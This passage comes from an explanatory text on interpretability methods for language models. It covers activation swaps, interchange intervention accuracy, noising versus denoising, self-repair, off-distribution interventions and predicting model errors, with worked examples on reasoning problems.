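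If the divisor is a prime such as 41, no multiplier loses information, so every number matters. With such divisors, the model's accuracy dropped sharply, and even the last intermediate result was no longer decodable. The same contrast appeared in a second task without arithmetic, where the researchers directly controlled how many states each operation merged.

Deductions can lose information too. If the last rule requires Harry to be both kind and rich, and the text says he isn't rich, a model can skip the steps that lead to "kind" and still answer correctly. A test of step-by-step logic therefore needs problems in which every step affects the answer.

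### What carries over from a single pass

When a model writes out its reasoning, it still produces each token in a single forward pass over the text so far, so a circuit from a single-pass experiment can describe how it writes one step. For example, Hong and colleagues' circuit in Gemma and Mistral explains the first token of a short written proof. The same attention heads may not be active late in a long solution, because by then the model can copy from its own text instead of searching the premises.

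Conclusions about layers don't extend to a whole written solution. Even a swap after the last layer can affect the solution if it is made well before the final token. For example, a swap at the token before "round" can make the model write "cold" instead, which may change everything that follows. Layer depth alone also no longer gives the order of the steps, because the model computes the late layers for the first sentence before the early layers for the second.

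Scoring also has to change, because the model Bogdan and colleagues studied got each problem right only some of the time, and a single changed answer after a swap could be chance. The baseline has to be how often the answer changes across repeated runs without a swap.

For the Harry problem, a researcher could run each swap twice, first holding the rest of the written solution fixed up to the answer, then letting the model write it again. If the answer changes only when the model rewrites the solution, the swap worked by changing what the model wrote. If the answer changes even when the text is fixed, information from the swapped site also reaches it through the activations.

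## What a swap can and cannot establish

A model may not carry out the proposed procedure even if a researcher correctly predicts the result of every swap. Swaps can also fail when the hypothesis is correct, so a researcher could wrongly reject it.

### Several procedures can fit the same swaps

Suppose a text says that Harry is round if he is tall, rich and kind. At some site the model has three neurons, $p$, $q$ and $r$, one for each fact, with the value 1 if the text states that fact and 0 if not. A later layer outputs True when all three are 1 and Unknown otherwise. One researcher thinks the model first combines "tall" and "rich" into $X = p \text{ AND } q$ and then checks "kind". Another thinks it first combines "rich" and "kind" into $Y = q \text{ AND } r$ and then checks "tall". They both use (0, 1, 1) as the base and (1, 1, 0) as the source:

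| Variable | Neurons to swap | New activation | Predicted answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ | First and second | (1, 1, 1) | True | True |
| $Y$ | Second and third | (0, 1, 0) | Unknown | Unknown |

Both hypotheses predict correctly on all 64 base-source pairs, so both are exact abstractions of the model. But the model checks the three facts in a single step and never computes $X$ or $Y$ separately.

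In the theory's defence, neither researcher has made a false prediction. Each procedure correctly describes what happens when someone changes two of the facts together. But it is a mistake to read either procedure as the order in which the model works. To check the order, the first researcher could swap $p$ alone. In this model that transfers "tall" without "rich", which would be impossible at a site that held only the combined result. Geiger and colleagues ran this kind of check in 2023 and found that BERT's supposed representation of the relation between two words consisted of the two words themselves.

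A narrow set of inputs can also lead researchers to the wrong cause. Suppose every test problem says that Harry is both tall and old, or says neither, and the model uses only "tall". A researcher who proposes that "old" triggers the rule will see every prediction confirmed, including those for swaps of the intermediate result. The hypothesis fails only on problems that state one fact without the other.

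One could restrict the hypothesis to cases where the two facts occur together. Its predictions would then be right, but the explanation would still be based on the wrong fact. Adding problems where one fact holds without the other works better, provided the researcher notices that the facts coincide. That is easy to notice with "tall" and "old" but much harder with a property like the number of rules, which led BERT to wrong answers in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

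A model may also use different procedures for different inputs. If it applies the rule to 80 per cent of problems and a shortcut to the rest, and a swap works only when the model applies the rule to both base and source, then 64 per cent of swaps succeed. A site that transfers the variable unreliably on every problem could have the same score. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by sorting the failures by input, because a shortcut makes the same problems fail repeatedly. Researchers in the early BERT studies sorted inputs this way when they searched for cliques.

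### When a second cause hides the first

When either of two sites is sufficient to produce an answer, noising them one at a time can miss both, as in the OR circuit described earlier. Suppose a model stores "the rule applies" at two sites, A and B, and answers True if at least one of them holds the value 1. If both hold 1, changing either one alone leaves the answer at True.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects this to an old problem in the philosophy of causation. If Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and both rocks hit it at once, either rock alone would have broken it, which philosophers call *overdetermination*. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's is only a backup, which they call *preemption*.

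Preemption is easier to detect in a model than overdetermination. Researchers can disable the component they have already found and look for others that now matter. With overdetermination, they haven't found a first component to disable, so they have to test combinations. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

It is uncertain how often this happens. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model. Causes in a network usually add up, so each has some measurable effect, which is another reason to report logit differences alongside IIA.

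#### Measuring how much the rest of the model matters

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, put a number on the difference between noising and denoising. They compare four runs, in which a component and the rest of the model each receive either clean or corrupted information:

$$\text{INT} = Y_{\text{both clean}} - Y_{\text{only component clean}} - Y_{\text{only rest clean}} + Y_{\text{neither clean}}$$

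Here $Y$ is the output, such as a logit difference, and INT is the *interaction* between the component and everything that bypasses it. For site A in the example, where an answer of True counts as 1, INT is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If the model needed both sites in order to answer True, INT would be 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Denoising measures the component's effect without the interaction, while noising measures the effect plus the interaction.

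Denoising and noising can give very different results for the same head. In GPT-2 small, on the sentences about John and Mary, restoring head 9 in layer 9 in a corrupted run (denoising) raised the logit difference by 2.58, while corrupting it in a clean run (noising) lowered the logit difference by only 0.29. Of the 144 heads, it ranks first by denoising and twelfth by noising. Four known backup heads rank between 4 and 12 by denoising, but between 15 and 128 by noising.

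The rankings agree much better when the clean and corrupted prompts are similar. Their correlation was 0.92 when the researchers only exchanged the names and 0.51 when they used prompts in which no name occurs twice. Similar prompts also give cleaner effects, but a researcher who uses them may miss part of the mechanism. With exchanged names, noising would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, although these heads help the model detect the repeated name.

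#### Does the model repair itself?

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured each layer's importance to factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model in two ways. They calculated how much the layer adds directly to the answer's logit, and they measured how far the logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with outputs from other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. It should have been at least as large, because the replacement also disturbs later layers.

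When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18, later layers partly compensated. Attention layer 20 contributed more to the correct answer, and some late MLPs that had reduced support for that answer did so less than before. The replacement still hurt performance on average. The model was trained without *dropout*, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

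The phrase "self-repair" suggests that a backup switches on when something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components are active all along. They studied true-or-false judgements about factual statements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons gradually from their base value towards their source value and measured how much each later component supported the original verdict:

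$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The dose $\lambda$ is 1 in the ordinary run, 0 halfway through the swap and −1 after a full swap. If a component's own contribution is 0 and $\gamma$ is −2, it opposes the verdict by 2 in the ordinary run and supports it by 2 after the swap. The component follows the same rule throughout, even though this change makes it look like a backup. If a component switched on only after damage, its contribution would stay flat and then rise as the dose fell.

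Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the dose, with 52 working against the main neurons and 16 reinforcing them. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the effects of intermediate doses well. The proportion working against the main neurons may not hold elsewhere, because Ahmad and colleagues picked components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood.

In logical tasks, such a *counterweight* pushes the output back towards the base input's answer after a full swap, so a site can hold the right variable and still fail to change the answer. Swapping at a series of doses would reveal a steady effect that does not show up in a single yes-or-no result.

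Other experiments suggest that standing opposition isn't the whole explanation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) follows one backup head in GPT-2 small whose direct contribution to the right name rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when the researchers removed the main heads. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As they did so, the backup heads responded more strongly, and other heads that had been suppressing the answer gradually stopped suppressing it.

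The rest of a model does not always help either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that corrupting the 26 heads of the known circuit in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. With the circuit corrupted, the other 118 heads pushed the model towards the wrong name, although they help when the circuit is intact.

#### Steps that don't reach the answer

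A component can also be part of the procedure and have no effect on the answer, because dependence at each step doesn't guarantee dependence from start to finish. In another example Mueller borrows from philosophy, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would have survived without any boulder.

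In an earlier study of Pythia-70M, researchers found a feature that helps the model continue numbered lists, but their circuit showed nothing feeding into it. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's own activation as the target instead of the final answer. This revealed a chain from features for single numbers to features for sequences of numbers to features for increasing sequences. A researcher testing a deduction with several steps could likewise measure each swap's effect on the next proposed site as well as on the answer.

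### States the model never enters

A full swap inserts a vector from an ordinary run, but swapping only part of an activation can create a vector that the model never produces. Suppose a model's activations at one site fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and the source is (1, 0) and the base is (0, 1). Replacing the base's first number with the source's gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the origin.

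In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates between some pairs of natural activations will produce an activation outside the region that natural activations occupy, unless that region is a box whose sides are parallel to the swapped coordinates. They also compared altered and natural activations in language models for three methods, including Boundless DAS on the price task. For all three, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than the natural ones were from each other.

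Such a departure can be harmless. If later layers use only the sign of a number, it doesn't matter that a swap combines a value of 1 with other values that normally accompany a 5. Grant and colleagues also give an example in which the departure is misleading. Their small network has three units after the site and assigns an input to class A if the units add up to more than 0, and otherwise to class B. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the average difference between the two classes:

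| Input | Activation at the site | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the change | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the change | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

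The intervention succeeds both times, but the first B becomes an A only through unit 3. Because that unit is inactive on every natural input, the first success isn't evidence of how the network normally recognizes class A. DAS can have a similar problem when it exploits dormant pathways.

A change can also look safe in one context and produce the wrong result in another. In an extended version of the network, the altered first B is classified as A while a separate context signal is below 0.75, but as an unrelated class C above that. Natural inputs don't produce C until the signal is higher still. Testing a swap in several contexts reduces this risk, though nobody can test them all.

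#### Keeping swaps close to natural activations

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty when training the alignment. For each swap, they average natural activations that already have the intended values of all the variables, then penalize the distance between the swapped activation and this average. On the price task, a small penalty brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA.

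They also tried a version on an artificial task with ten classes. The distance between swapped and natural activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99 per cent. Alignments with smaller distances scored higher on classes from a part of the task left out of training, and the distance accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in those scores.

The researchers warn that smaller distances don't rule out hidden pathways. Their small network shows why an average is an imperfect target. The average of its two A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), leaves all three units at 0, so the network would classify it as B.

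### Finding a fact and changing it

Using a swap to find where a model holds a fact may not show where to edit the weights to change that fact permanently. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested this with *Causal Tracing*, which adds noise to an input and restores activations until the right answer returns. The success of an edit was essentially unrelated to where tracing located the fact. Two well-known editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, work well on layers 4 to 9, although tracing often locates facts in other layers. The result also held for other localization methods, editing methods, models and datasets.

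This may be because restoring an activation shows only that it carries enough information to bring back one answer. An edit has to override that answer, and it can do so at any point in the computation, including at layers that contribute little to the original answer. Mueller suggests the finding may also arise because searches for important components miss redundant ones.

The 2023 experiments concerned stored facts, not rules in a prompt, but they still give a reason for caution about repairing faulty reasoning. Even if swaps show that a model holds the rule's condition in layer 10, training a different layer may correct its mistakes more effectively, so researchers have to test the edit separately.

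### Giving the hypothesis a chance to fail

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the field by arguing that networks contain explanations that researchers can extract. They require those explanations to be causal and falsifiable. On that view, a high IIA gives little support to a hypothesis unless the swaps could have contradicted it.

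The most useful swaps are those for which rival hypotheses predict different answers. In the example with three facts, suppose a single site might hold either $X$ (tall and rich) or $Y$ (rich and kind). The two hypotheses predict the same answer on 52 of the 64 pairs, so only the other 12 can distinguish them. For each serious rival hypothesis, a researcher should separately report the score on the pairs where the predictions differ.

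One hundred problems give 10,000 ordered pairs. If the researcher holds out a random fifth of these pairs for testing, almost every problem will still appear in training, and a flexible alignment can exploit what it learned about each one. Holding out whole problems, with their own names, properties and wording, is a much harder test.

#### Networks with a known answer

Researchers can also test the method on a network whose procedure they know. The tool Tracr compiles short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. InterpBench, a collection for testing interpretability methods, includes 129 of these programs. If a method can't recover the program from such a network, researchers have little reason to trust it on Llama or Gemma.

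Success on compiled networks is less informative, because they are unusually tidy. Tracr gives each variable its own directions, perpendicular to the others, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. In 99 of the 129 programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction for any component or pair of inputs. In the other 30, they found none in nearly half of the cases where changing a component affected the output. A method could therefore do well on these networks without being tested on the redundancy that hides causes in GPT-2. Mueller proposes deliberately building test networks with backups and duplicate causes.

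#### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

A hypothesis about a model's procedure should also help predict what the model does on new inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used DAS to find the directions that hold a task's key variable, then used those directions to estimate whether the model's answer to a new problem was correct. On the price task, their main method works like this:

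1. Run the model on the new problem and save its answer and the value along the learned directions.
2. Insert that value into runs on several familiar problems that the model solves correctly.
3. Count how often those runs now give the answer that the model gave to the new problem.

If they usually do, the model has probably computed the variable in its normal way, and the method rates the answer as likely to be correct. The researchers compared this with the model's own confidence and with a probe that they had trained to recognize correct answers. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.50. For confidence, the table shows the best of four variants:

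| Task | Inputs | Swaps of the key variable | Confidence | Probe at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price limits | Familiar | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Price limits | New currency format | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| John and Mary sentences | Familiar | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| John and Mary sentences | Another language | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | Familiar | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
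| MMLU | Distracting text added | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

The probe is the best method for familiar price problems but barely beats guessing once the currency format changes. The swap method's performance drops much less. Over ten such changes in five tasks, it scored highest in eight, and its average score was 13.84 per cent higher than earlier methods'.

This is some of the best evidence that the variables found by swaps are more than a product of the test prompts. The advantage is largest where the researchers know the procedure well. On MMLU, whose questions range from law to algebra, they know only how the model selects a choice, and the gain is small. The price version will also rate a wrong answer as correct if the model stores a clear but wrong result, because inserting that result into the familiar problems consistently reproduces the wrong answer.

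Huang and colleagues also found that alignments with higher IIA were generally better at predicting whether the model would answer correctly. But some sites in early layers had an IIA close to 100 per cent and predicted poorly, because the model computes the values there whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. In the Harry problem, the word "Tall" after the first layer would be such a site. A swap there reliably changes the rule, but the model has not yet applied that rule, and most of its mistakes could still happen later.
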